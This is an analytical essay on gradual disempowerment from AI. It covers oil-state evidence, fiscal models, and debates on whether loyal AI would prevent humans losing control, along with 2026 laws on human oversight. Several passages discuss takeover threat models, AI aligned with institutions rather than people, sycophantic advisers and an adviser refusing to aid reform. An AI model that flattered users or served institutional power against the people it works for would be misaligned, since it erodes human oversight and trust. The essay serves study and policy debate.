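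Being needed did not by itself guarantee people good treatment. Russia's tsars relied on peasants as soldiers and taxpayers but still kept millions of them in serfdom until 1861. The merchants did better because they could withhold what the king wanted. AI could therefore weaken workers' bargaining position well before it takes their jobs, because an employer who could soon replace them has less reason to meet their demands.

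David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, extended the argument to modern democracy in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," and argued that democracy spread because countries whose people had schooling and a say in politics grew richer and fought better than their rivals.

South Korea and Taiwan support this account. Kulveit and colleagues note that both invested in education under authoritarian rule and became democracies about two generations later. The Soviet Union fits less well, because it trained millions of engineers and soldiers but held no free elections for most of its history. The spread of schools is also ambiguous evidence. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan, whom the paper cites, argues that governments often built public schools after violent unrest to teach obedience. Duvenaud calls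 himself an amateur in these subjects and hopes historians and sociologists will do the analysis better.

Duvenaud expects governments to restrict freedom once they stop needing workers. Most people today are too busy to block roads all day. If 30 or 40 per cent had no job, many more could protest, and governments would have less reason to let people move about freely, because fewer would have to get to work. Wiblin saw a tension in this, since people would be losing political power just when they had the most time to use it. Duvenaud replied that governments would crack down because protest had become so effective.

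A crackdown requires people willing to carry it out. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated surveillance and weapons would remove the protection that such refusals provide. A government would only have to replace enough soldiers that the rest could no longer stop a crackdown by refusing to take part.

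### What oil states show

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already need little money from their citizens because they live on oil revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such governments become more independent of the population because they don't need its taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2018) sums up the idea as "no taxation, no representation." Drago applies it to AI in *The Intelligence Curse*. He expects that if governments and companies earned their income from AI, they would stop paying to educate people or support the unemployed, because they would get no return on either.

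Many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed this. A country with oil might have a dictator for an unrelated historical reason, so they compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They found no sign that oil held democracy back. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, only eight seemed to become less democratic as their resource income rose. Nineteen became more democratic, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

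Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries, and oil had no clear effect on democracy. Then governments nationalised the industry. By one estimate they cite, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but after 1980 those without it did so more than twice as often.

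Andersen and Ross also explain why Haber and Menaldo missed this. Oil producers became more democratic after the 1970s, but more slowly than the rest of the world. Comparing each country with its own past misses that gap, which makes oil look harmless. Lall later used statistical methods to fill in missing data and got results that support Andersen and Ross. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove nationalisation was the cause, although the timing fits.

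The effect of oil income on democracy is modest by Andersen and Ross's own estimates. In one version of their model, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. When they date the change to 1984 instead of 1980, the drop is 4.7 points. They think these figures are too low because they average in democracies, where oil may do no harm. Even so, they estimate that oil explains only about 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores among the authoritarian producers it affects.

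The effect also appears to reverse when oil production falls. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil output had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend. This is good evidence that a government's source of income matters, and it suggests that people who lose influence in this way can regain it. But oil wells run dry, and there is no similar reason to expect income from AI to decline.

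The most reassuring evidence for existing democracies comes from Wiens and colleagues, who studied 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. They found that dependence on natural resources made dictatorships less likely to become democracies, but had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. When Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States discovered huge oil reserves, they already had institutions that could hold leaders to account. If AI income works like oil income, a country that is democratic when the money arrives would probably stay democratic, as Norway did.

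Norway is only a partial test, however. Oil revenue replaced some of the tax the state needed from Norwegians, but they still paid the rest, worked, served in the army and ran the ministries. AI could replace most of these contributions at once, and no country has been through that.

Oil states are also better evidence that citizens lose influence than that they suffer hardship. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is hard to reconcile with Saudi Arabia being a high-income country where citizens get free health care and pay no income tax. Saudi citizens have little say in government, but many live well. In Qatar, foreigners hold more than nine in ten jobs, and the country could hardly function without them. Its government is still far more generous to its citizens than to these workers,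 so need alone evidently doesn't determine whom a government looks after.

### Who would collect the income from AI?

The comparison assumes that governments can tax AI as easily as they can sell oil. They now depend heavily on taxing work. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 European Union countries and finds that automation could worsen their deficits even while raising output and wages, because governments tax labour at a higher rate than capital.

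Suppose a country has an income of 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners of capital. If it taxes wages at 40 per cent and capital income at 20 per cent, it raises 24 from workers and 8 from owners, so three-quarters of its revenue comes from work. If workers' income drops to 20 and owners' income rises to 80, revenue falls from 32 to 24, and only a third comes from work. If automation also doubles the country's income, revenue rises to 48, but workers still supply only a third of it, so the government is richer than it was at the start and needs its workers less.

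Whether a state ends up richer depends on what it taxes and where the profits go. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that ordinary corporate tax and a tax on robots would reach almost none of the lasting profit from AI. A levy on AI companies' revenue, or on profits they send abroad, would reach more, though it would also shrink the amount left to tax.

A country that buys its AI from foreign suppliers might therefore look more like an oil producer before nationalisation, with most of the profit going abroad. Its government would still need to tax its people, but they would earn less. The danger that a government could ignore its citizens is greatest in countries that collect taxes from AI companies or own them. Elsewhere, governments might want to help people but lack the money.

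### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of human influence in the economy, politics and culture to reinforce one another. Suppose software replaces half of a country's inspectors, clerks and accountants. Their households have less to spend, and their unions lose members' fees and the threat of a strike. Parliament then debates a levy on AI revenue to support people who have lost their jobs. The unions can still bring out voters, but AI suppliers can pay for campaigns and threaten to move abroad. If the levy fails, the next people to lose their jobs get less protection and have even less money to campaign for it.

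How far this goes depends on how much each loss adds to the next. Let $d$ be the first loss, measured in percentage points of national income, and suppose that every point lost weakens people's political position enough to cost them another $g$ points. If $g$ lies between −1 and 1, the total loss is

$$d + gd + g^2d + \dots = \frac{d}{1-g}$$

If the first loss is 10 points, people lose 20 points in total when $g$ is 0.5 and 50 when $g$ is 0.8. If $g$ is 1 or more, the losses continue until people have nothing left to lose.

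But $g$ could be negative. People who lose their jobs can become a large and angry group of voters, and politicians may compete to help them. In the 1930s, when unemployment reached levels Americans had never seen, the United States created unemployment insurance and public pensions. If $g$ is −0.5, an initial loss of 10 points shrinks to under 7. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways $g$ could be positive but do not estimate it. Duvenaud's prediction of mass protest suggests that $g$ might start negative and turn positive only if governments suppressed the protesters.

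### Pensioners, shareholders and old promises

Rich countries already support many people who produce little, including children, pensioners and people too disabled to work. Public pensions alone cost them about 8 per cent of national income on average. This suggests that governments do not care only for the people they need.

Defenders of the argument can reply that today's dependants have relatives who work and vote. A government that abolished pensions would anger the pensioners' children, who would have to support their parents and who expect to grow old themselves. Institutions also have a reason to serve children, because they will work one day. If hardly anyone worked, dependants would have few working relatives to defend them.

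The reply is fair, but it doesn't rule out that the vote protects people. Even counting schools, public spending per person in the United States is considerably higher for old people, who vote, than for children, who don't, although the country needs the children's future work and not the pensioners'. Countries that give foreign aid spend well under half of one per cent of their national income on it, and the recipients neither vote nor pay taxes in those countries. Goodwill towards strangers seems to be weak protection, while a vote protects people quite well even after they stop working. Nobody knows whether it would still do so in a country where most voters had stopped working.

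People could also live on what they own. Wiblin suggested to Duvenaud that if humans own the AI systems, the profits go to humans. The law could require human ownership. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. The aim is to let courts find someone responsible when an AI system does harm, but the rule would also give people a legal claim to the profits.

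That claim would be worth most to people who are already rich. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that each person has only one brain, but a few people can own most of the capital. An accountant who loses her job loses the income from an asset she was born with, and she may have no shares to replace that income.

Duvenaud doubts that even the owners would be safe. England's aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the industrial revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once owned everything became figureheads. These examples are less frightening than he intends, since many aristocratic families stayed comfortable for generations and Britain's king still has his palaces. Duvenaud concedes that people might collect a small share of the profits for ever, but he thinks they would be very vulnerable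 while they did.

People's income could rise even as their share of the economy shrank, but it might buy far less land. Suppose the economy grows to 100 times its present size while people's share of income falls from 60 per cent to 1 per cent. Their income would still rise by two-thirds. But if land became 100 times as expensive because AI companies wanted it for data centres and power stations, that income would buy only about a sixtieth as much land as before. People who already owned their homes wouldn't have to pay the higher price, but they might have to pay a property tax based on it. Duvenaud expects the most dangerous period to begin only once a family's acre of garden looks like a selfish waste of land and energy.

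Those who own nothing would need transfers, such as a regular payment to every citizen. Kulveit and colleagues object that this would not solve the problem, because recipients would depend on a government that no longer needs them. Duvenaud adds that recipients would compete for a fixed sum and might resent each other's free speech, since a neighbour who argued well could win money at their expense. He acknowledges that they could also campaign together for a larger sum. Equal payments would remove much of the conflict, because nobody would have to decide whose way of life deserved more.

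Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and politicians have fought over the amount ever since. Voters with jobs managed to keep this popular payment, but even they couldn't fully protect it.

Laws and habits can also outlast the interests that created them. Most hereditary peers kept their seats in Britain's House of Lords until 1999, long after landowners had stopped dominating the economy. Kulveit and colleagues counter that governments have sometimes seized property and revoked rights within a few years. Custom therefore probably gives people time to act, but doesn't guarantee that they can.

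Competition between countries might shorten that time. Duvenaud fears that governments which protect their people will fall behind those that don't. How far they fall behind depends on what the protection costs. American consumers now spend about 70 per cent of GDP. In an economy 100 times as large, the same spending would be only 0.7 per cent of GDP. A rival that stopped supporting its people altogether would therefore gain very little, unless the land and energy they used had become scarce by then.

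### Which facts would decide it?

Researchers could estimate $g$ in places that have already lost many jobs. If towns whose factories closed later received more public money and more favourable laws, political reactions limit the damage. If they received less as their incomes fell, the chain that Kulveit and colleagues describe is already happening on a small scale. Earlier job losses are an imperfect guide, because the rest of the country kept working and could afford to help.

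It matters just as much whether governments give citizens a firm claim to AI income before or after they start receiving it. Norway's experience suggests the order makes a large difference. Some of this is already visible in what governments tax and who owns the companies that supply AI.

The hardest thing to know in advance is whether a government would accept losing an election if it no longer needed its voters' work or taxes. As long as soldiers and police are human, some may refuse to help it stay in power. If machines replaced them, the outcome would depend on whose orders the machines followed.

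## Would AI systems loyal to people prevent it?

The danger might seem to disappear if the machines that replaced soldiers and officials did what people wanted. Suppose the licensing director's software is completely loyal to her, and she asks whether she is losing control of the office. It answers truthfully that nobody on her staff has been able to judge a care-home file since the spring, and it recommends keeping six trained inspectors. If every minister, shareholder and voter had advice this good, it is hard to see why a society would let itself lose control.

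Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raised this objection in the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. He assumes that developers can align each AI system with the person it serves at little extra cost. People who run organisations would then ask their AI systems for advice, and if they learned that a plan would leave everyone powerless, they would choose another. He expects people to keep explicit control of organisations, and at least some of those people to have AI representatives looking after their interests. A company's shareholders, for example, gain nothing by ending up dead or powerless. If a few organisations went wrong anyway, the rest of society could take them to court. Duvenaud called the objection obvious and said the paper had not directly addressed it.

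Greenblatt's argument relies on self-interest rather than public spirit. He thinks almost nobody in charge of an organisation would hand it to an AI system that served the organisation's mission and ignored them, because they would lose their own power. He accepts that the argument isn't conclusive, since people pursuing power separately could in principle do so much damage that they all lost out, but he has not seen a plausible account of how this would happen.

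The researcher Tom Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, handing decisions to aligned AI could increase their effective control, and refusing could be a grave mistake. In the example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, the director likewise did slightly better by deciding less, as long as the software's goals were close to hers. But Davidson's advice applies only once there is strong evidence that the systems are aligned, and the director would have trouble getting that evidence after her experts had left.

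Davidson also thinks people can deal with these problems as they arise, because a gradual loss of power would leave time to study them and respond with AI's help. A coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, may be unstoppable by the time it is obvious. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned and all humans still lose power is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. On that ratio, someone who put each of those dangers at 20 per cent would put this one at 2 per cent. Davidson describes his notes as very rough, the result of a couple of days' work.

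### Loyal to whom?

In his reply to Davidson, Jan Kulveit says he expects the AI systems in institutions to be aligned with those institutions rather than with the people nominally in charge. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, whose predecessors go back to the thirteenth century. Kings once had considerable influence over customs duties and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no influence over how much it collects or where the money goes.

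Kulveit thinks presidents and chief executives are already partly in this position. They receive power, status and money, and in return they help the institution survive and grow. If a government's AI systems were aligned with the state as a whole, he expects people would end up approving whatever the systems proposed. If the systems were aligned with the president personally, the country would be moving towards dictatorship, which the state and its citizens would resist.

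Davidson asks why the people in office wouldn't foresee this and change the systems' goals, and why a system aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's official aims, such as protecting its people. Duvenaud offers a possible answer, in which a government adopts a slightly superhuman AI system and officials argue over its principles. Some want it to care about world peace and others want it to put the country first, so it gets a muddled mixture. Factions then compete to rewrite the principles, and the system ends up serving the growth of one part of the state. Ministries have muddled aims too, but their staff can object or stall when a faction goes too far.

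The British monarchy's present position supports Kulveit's argument better than its history does. As another participant pointed out, kings didn't lose power without noticing. Parliament's army defeated Charles I, who was executed in 1649, and James II was overthrown in 1688, which looks more like a takeover. The power also went to other people, and most Britons now have far more say in government than they did under Charles. But Charles's reign does show that loyal advisers may not be enough. Parliament condemned one of his most capable ministers, the Earl of Strafford, and Charles agreed to the execution.

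If the minister ordered the licensing office's software to refuse applications from political opponents, its response would depend on whom it served, even if it were perfectly aligned. Software that served the minister would comply. Software that served the director would report the order to her, and she would have to decide whether to risk her job by resisting it. Software that served the law would refuse the order, though somebody would have to decide what the law meant. A restaurant owner's own AI system, even with perfect alignment, could help her appeal but couldn't grant the licence.

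Kulveit imagines someone asking an honest AI adviser whether people are losing control. The adviser politely confirms that they are, and that preventing it would take a massive reform of government. It then explains that it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government, because government-aligned systems are supervising it, and offers mental health advice instead.

### One person and five AI workers

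A participant in the same discussion compared two firms. One employs a person for $5,000 a month and five AI workers for another $5,000. Its competitor spends the same $10,000 on ten AI workers. If every worker produces the same amount, the first firm produces six units and the second ten. The second firm's cost per unit is therefore 40 per cent lower, so it can charge less than the first firm spends on production. Investors prefer the second firm, and the first goes bankrupt even if its human worker follows excellent advice from loyal AI.

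If that person owned the firm, she could escape bankruptcy by replacing herself with five more AI workers, which would let the firm match the competitor at once. Greenblatt responds to this line of argument by saying that handing decisions to AI is fine, and that what matters is who eventually gets to spend the profits. But if she still took $5,000 a month out of the firm to live on, the firm would have the same problem as before. In a firm with 1,000 AI workers, though, her $5,000 would add only half a per cent to costs. Ownership therefore protects people with large firms much better than people with small ones.

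It also gives her control of the firm only if the AI workers are loyal. If she tells them to stop supplying a dangerous care home, they stop, and she can trust their report that they have. She has much less control over the market. If she wants a human inspector to visit every home and her competitors don't do the same, her AI workers can warn her accurately that she will lose her customers, but she may still have to give up the visits or lose the firm. A law requiring every firm to arrange these visits would solve this, so she also needs influence over the state.

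What a person owns also depends on the state. A participant replying on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. The participant added that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advice. Another replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. The rules would therefore favour the people who could invest, which is a reason to expect inequality among humans rather than control by machines.

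### The monkeys and the city

Duvenaud calls his story about monkeys the closest simple analogy he has found to his worry. The monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a human city, where all the important economic activity happens. Some monkeys have human advocates who work earnestly for them. Other people, companies and government bodies in the city care only about their own growth and security. The advocates see what is happening, but they can't always make as much money as people with no monkeys to look after, and they gradually become a small group with little power. The city bids for the forest or taxes it heavily. Even monkeys with investments eventually have to sell, and then rent ruins them.

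Suppose the forest and the monkeys' investment fund are each worth 100. The city taxes land at 1 per cent a year, land prices rise by 10 per cent a year, and the fund earns 5 per cent. The fund grows to about 178 over the first 22 years, so the advocates can report good results throughout that period. After that, the tax takes more than the fund earns, and in the 37th year the fund can't cover the tax.

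The advocates could make the fund last a century if they found investments that rose in value as fast as the land. If they persuaded the city to exempt the forest from the tax, the monkeys could keep it for as long as the exemption lasted. Good advocates can find the right investments and draft the exemption, but they can't make the city grant it. To get it, the monkeys would need votes, something the city wanted, or an older law the city still respected.

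Honest advocates might also lose the argument. In his interview with Wiblin for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud suggests that the resources needed to support one human might support millions of virtual beings who seemed more sympathetic and morally better. Keeping "legacy" humans might then look irresponsible, and a loyal representative might not be able to show otherwise.

Davidson argues that people would be in a different position from the monkeys, because an economy run by AI would start out supplying people with goods, whereas the human economy has never been organised to supply monkeys. Humans would also own the city at the beginning. Davidson sees no reason why competition would force humans to let AI systems own wealth, because an owner can let her systems make as much money as possible unsupervised and still keep the proceeds.

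Duvenaud's story therefore assumes that part of the city is already independent of the monkeys. People could prevent that independence if all AI systems were loyal and none owned property. But to someone with no shares and little political influence, a company owned by a few billionaires might seem as independent as one that owned itself.

### Does loyalty get cheaper?

Even if everyone had a loyal AI representative, the representatives would have to deal with one another. Duvenaud imagines neighbouring states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might agree to end the race, or they might compete to make threats they couldn't withdraw. A state with a weaker diplomat might also refuse a complicated deal for fear of losing out later. Duvenaud is unsure which would happen, and thinks it depends on whether such collective-action problems get easier or harder to solve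 as everyone becomes more intelligent.

Davidson is more optimistic because only a few countries and companies lead in AI. Their leaders deal with one another repeatedly, so they can punish cheating, and truthful AI could help them find a deal. But when he argues against his own view as strongly as he can, he says that promises are hard to check. Before one country's AI system can vouch for another's, it has to inspect the other's code and training data. The second country won't allow this because it can't be sure the inspecting system isn't spying.

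Greenblatt and another participant disagreed about how much loyalty costs. Suppose two companies race to build powerful AI, the winner takes everything, and only the second company cares whether people stay in charge. The second company's lead is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three. If it delays by $d$ months to work on alignment, and the work succeeds with probability $q$, the chance that its people end up in control is

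$$\frac{3-d}{6}\,q$$

In Greenblatt's example, if alignment is already solved, the company needs no delay and its people have an even chance. A one-month delay to align its AI, which succeeds half the time, reduces this to one in six. A longer delay may not help, since two months with a 90 per cent success rate would give only 15 per cent. Greenblatt regards this as a problem of misaligned AI and doubts that the name "gradual disempowerment" fits it. He also expects the company to need the delay only once, since aligned systems could help to align their successors.

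The other participant expected the trade-off between loyalty and competitiveness to return with every generation of AI. A perfectly loyal system might tell its owner that it can build a successor strong enough to beat her competitors, but with only a 90 per cent chance of being loyal. She might well accept, because refusing could ruin her. If she took the same risk seven times, the chance that all seven successors were loyal would be $0.9^7$, or about 48 per cent. If the risk halved each time, because loyal systems were getting better at building loyal successors, the chance that all were loyal would stay above 81 per cent, however many were built.

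Much of the disagreement is about which of these two patterns is more accurate. Davidson thinks the second is plausible, because millions of AI researchers could work on alignment for years while people slowly lost influence. But he accepts that alignment might get harder as systems become more capable and their work more complicated. Neither side offers measurements that would settle the disagreement.

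### Advice, correction and wisdom

An AI system is corrigible if it lets people correct it, retrain it or switch it off. If every system were corrigible, that would remove only one of Christiano's two obstacles, the machines' resistance. People might still be unable to reverse a mistake because they had no other way to get the work done.

People also have to know what to correct. Duvenaud expects people to be wrong about something important in most situations, even after long consultation with an AI system. Developers could train the system to make sure people reach the right decision, but it would then be persuading them to accept its judgement. An explanation is supposed to give people a chance to correct the system, and they would lose much of that chance.

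Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, described a similar dilemma. People want things that conflict, such as a safe future and not having to question their own beliefs. An adviser that satisfies their current wishes might help them avoid questioning those beliefs. One that made them wiser might serve them better, but it would be changing what they wanted, so it is less clear that they would be in control.

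The market might favour the first kind. Davidson imagines companies giving up on truthful AI because customers prefer flattery and the truth makes the companies look bad. Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often to potentially disempowering conversations, which makes this somewhat more believable. Davidson doubts it would go far, since customers can check many answers and companies need accurate ones for their own use. Truthfulness learned on those questions may carry over to others.

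How many people need to follow good advice depends on the problem. If only one investor in a hundred followed good advice about the long-term future, those few could still keep their share of influence, so humanity's loss would be terrible but not total. A treaty to slow an arms race, however, might fail even if half the countries followed good advice, because the other half would keep racing.

### A few people in command

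In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz treats gradual disempowerment as the baseline even if developers align AI with its users and makers, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long. Davidson expects that, with AI aligned this way, the officials, executives and owners who commanded the systems would keep their influence even if most people lost theirs. They could let the market replace everyone else's work, which would leave few people able to oppose them even if nobody had planned a coup.

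One of the paper's other authors replied that even the elite could lose control. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI system do as it pleased with his domain afterwards. Competitors would then feel pressure to make similar deals. Davidson objected that a leader with aligned AI could hand his domain to a system that represented his interests. The author answered that people might knowingly give up the long term for an advantage now. This is possible, but if an aligned system costs no more, it is hard to see what a leader would gain by choosing one that isn't aligned.

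In Davidson's outcome, someone could still change course on purpose, so by that test humanity has not lost control. Greenblatt says the typical person shouldn't find this reassuring. He thinks those in charge could easily afford to keep everyone alive, since feeding all of humanity costs around 1 per cent of the world's income. That is roughly $140 a year for each person, enough for basic food and little else. A richer world could provide much more for the same share, but the people in charge would still decide how much to give.

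Davidson suggests that AI systems could represent everyone's political interests, which would help people notice when a proposed law harmed them and organise against it. People would still need elections, courts or property that those in command could not ignore. For example, a restaurant owner's loyal AI lawyer might write an excellent appeal against the loss of her licence, but the appeal could be ignored if the law no longer required anyone to hear it.

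## Would people notice in time, and what could they do?

Officials have to hear appeals because people once demanded laws requiring it, and people who saw their influence shrinking might demand new ones. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, a paper from the Czech Academy of Sciences, says writers on gradual disempowerment leave this reaction out. He argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe only feedback in which each loss of influence leads to the next, and hardly mention the strikes, revolts and changes of mind that could slow or stop the process.

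Opposition could start well before AI has replaced many people, because people respond to what they think is happening. Just as a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe a rumour and withdraw their money, accountants who lose their jobs because of high interest rates may blame AI and campaign against it. Jedlička adds that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled and may be better at organising than earlier opponents of machines. Hollywood's writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won limits on its use.

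Countries also adopt AI at different speeds. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which 90 per cent of American managers said they had at least one tool for automated management, compared with 79 per cent in Europe and 40 per cent in Japan. Such differences make a permanent loss of control less likely, because a licensing office that had lost all its caseworkers could train new ones with help from a country that had kept its own.

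Some of the reactions Jedlička describes would speed up the process. People whose income depends on AI companies and users who grow attached to AI companions may defend the technology. Others may resist because they feel a machine is limiting their choices, a response psychologists call reactance.

Jedlička's criticism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do consider attempts to resist, including governments restraining companies, but expect many of them to fail. Jedlička makes a good case that people will resist, but not that they will succeed. One of his main examples is the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. The government sent soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines continued to spread. Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting effect, and that suppressing one can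 strengthen the existing order for decades.

### A break before the technology arrives

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI begins to advance so fast that it transforms society. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in society caused by people expecting this point, whether or not it arrives. The reaction counts only if it is strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so protest or slow regulation isn't enough.

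If voters came to believe that software would run every ministry within five years, they might elect a party that bans it from public offices, and so prevent the outcome they expected. But the same belief could also put students off civil service careers, which would give ministries more reason to buy software. Jedlička accepts that anticipating AI can speed it up as well as slow it down. He gives no measure of how strong a reaction must be to count as a social singularity, so it would be hard to tell whether one had begun.

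He also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before unrest broke out, seemingly without warning. If voters rejected the licensing office's software in the third year, most of the caseworkers would still be there. By the twelfth year, there might be nobody left who could do the work, and voters might have to keep the software anyway.

### Why people might not react

In his interview for RAND, Boudreaux said that losing control might feel like a convenience or a relief. Applicants to the licensing office now get an answer within an hour, so they have little reason to protest, and the director had a good reason for each change. Boudreaux worries that thousands or millions of such reasonable decisions could together leave no person really deciding anything.

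The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* points out that strict oversight tends to follow a disaster, as it did in nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The essay compares AI's effect on democracy to the 2008 financial crisis, which built up unnoticed. Everyone noticed that crisis when banks failed, but people who lost influence while staying comfortable might never see such a clear sign of trouble.

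Those who do notice may not be able to afford to act, like the head of the hammer company. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of that money on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make it harder for everyone else to organise. Perhaps few people are worried enough to try. CBS News quotes Jay Chooi, whose company tracks what robots can do, as saying that the danger hasn't entered "the mainstream consciousness."

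### What people did about AI in 2026

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". This counts against Jedlička's prediction that people who earn their living from AI will defend its expansion, since the signers are among those with the most to lose from a slowdown. But it supports his broader claim that people react to AI they expect as well as to AI they already have. Slower development would give institutions more time to prepare, but it wouldn't return any work to people, because the software already in the licensing office would stay there.

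President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. Opponents of federal safeguards usually cite the race with China, according to the Stimson Center, which fits the prediction that fear of losing ground prevents restraint. Trump preferred an agreement that makes AI companies responsible for the safety of their own systems. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) describes it as "morally binding". Even if the companies keep to the agreement, safe systems could still replace every caseworker.

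Illinois has passed a law on auditing AI developers. These audits can help with dangers such as hacking or weapons, but they would protect human decision-making only if the auditors also checked whether the developers' customers could still manage without the software.

California came closer to addressing the problem when its lawmakers approved more than 20 AI bills. *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* (Miller, 2026) reports that one aim was to keep people legally responsible for important decisions. On 30 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies primarily on software, a person must corroborate the result. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads an employee's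 timecards and reports chronic absence. If a reviewer checks her file and finds that she is on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's finding against her.

This requires more than a signature, but the reviewer needn't gather new evidence. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier version called for "an independent investigation" with supporting information such as personnel files or interviews. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that under the final law, the reviewer may use either other evidence or the information behind the software's output. A reviewer who relies on the same timecards as the software might therefore overlook the same missing fact. An employer could also try to avoid the duty by claiming that the software was only one of several factors.

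Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and work assignments. He objected that it would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The new law takes effect in July 2027, nearly 21 months after the veto. If the licensing office loses four caseworkers a year, it loses seven in that time, which would still leave plenty if it started with forty but none if it started with seven.

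The law protects workers from unfair dismissal by a machine, but it doesn't stop an employer from replacing them with one. It also doesn't affect how the licensing office judges a care home. Two other Californian laws do more to keep decisions with experts. One bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The other prohibits lawyers from fully handing over core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI, according to Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers*. The effect of these laws will depend on how "judgement" and "fully" are interpreted. A lawyer who changes two sentences of an AI-drafted brief has arguably not fully handed over the work, even though she gets no practice at writing a brief herself.

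People noticed AI in 2026, and some got laws passed. They reacted much more strongly than an account of passive decline would suggest. But most of the reaction concerned dangerous systems or unfair treatment, and very little concerned whether institutions could still function without AI.

### Making people stop and think

Mitchell, an AI researcher at the company Hugging Face, wants developers to slow users down on purpose, which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call strategic friction in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. A caseworker might have to record her own view of a care home before seeing the software's, so that its answer doesn't influence hers. At important moments, the software might ask what evidence would change her mind. It might also offer several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject.

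Friction protects effective control if it makes the person signing off form a judgement, but if it only adds another box to tick, it preserves nothing more than formal approval. It also takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. A public office could introduce friction on its own, but a supplier that did so might lose customers to a rival whose system was easier to use, unless the law required all suppliers to do the same.

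Mitchell and colleagues also warn that poor checking could make AI systems harder to check. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate a system. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the system may learn to write that way, making mistakes harder for the next reviewer to spot. They present this as a possible feedback loop and haven't measured it. To the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines, they reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions and asks them to authorise it.

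### Keeping enough people who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux propose minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government, the military and critical infrastructure. For example, a rule might require three of a board's five members to be people. Software could then not outvote the people, but they could still approve whatever it recommended. A government could impose such a rule on its own licensing boards with little disadvantage. It would be much harder for one country to impose a minimum on its military if its rivals did not, because waiting for a human decision might lose a battle.

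The Stimson Center proposes that an identifiable person review every life-altering decision and give written reasons for approving or rejecting it. Someone affected by a decision, such as a restaurant owner, could then contest those reasons in court. But the reviewer could have software write the reasons, so the requirement works best if the reviewer has to explain and defend them in person.

Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making. This proposal comes closest to protecting effective control, because an office can't pass the test just by having people sign off on decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest preparing for the test by having people regularly do their work without AI.

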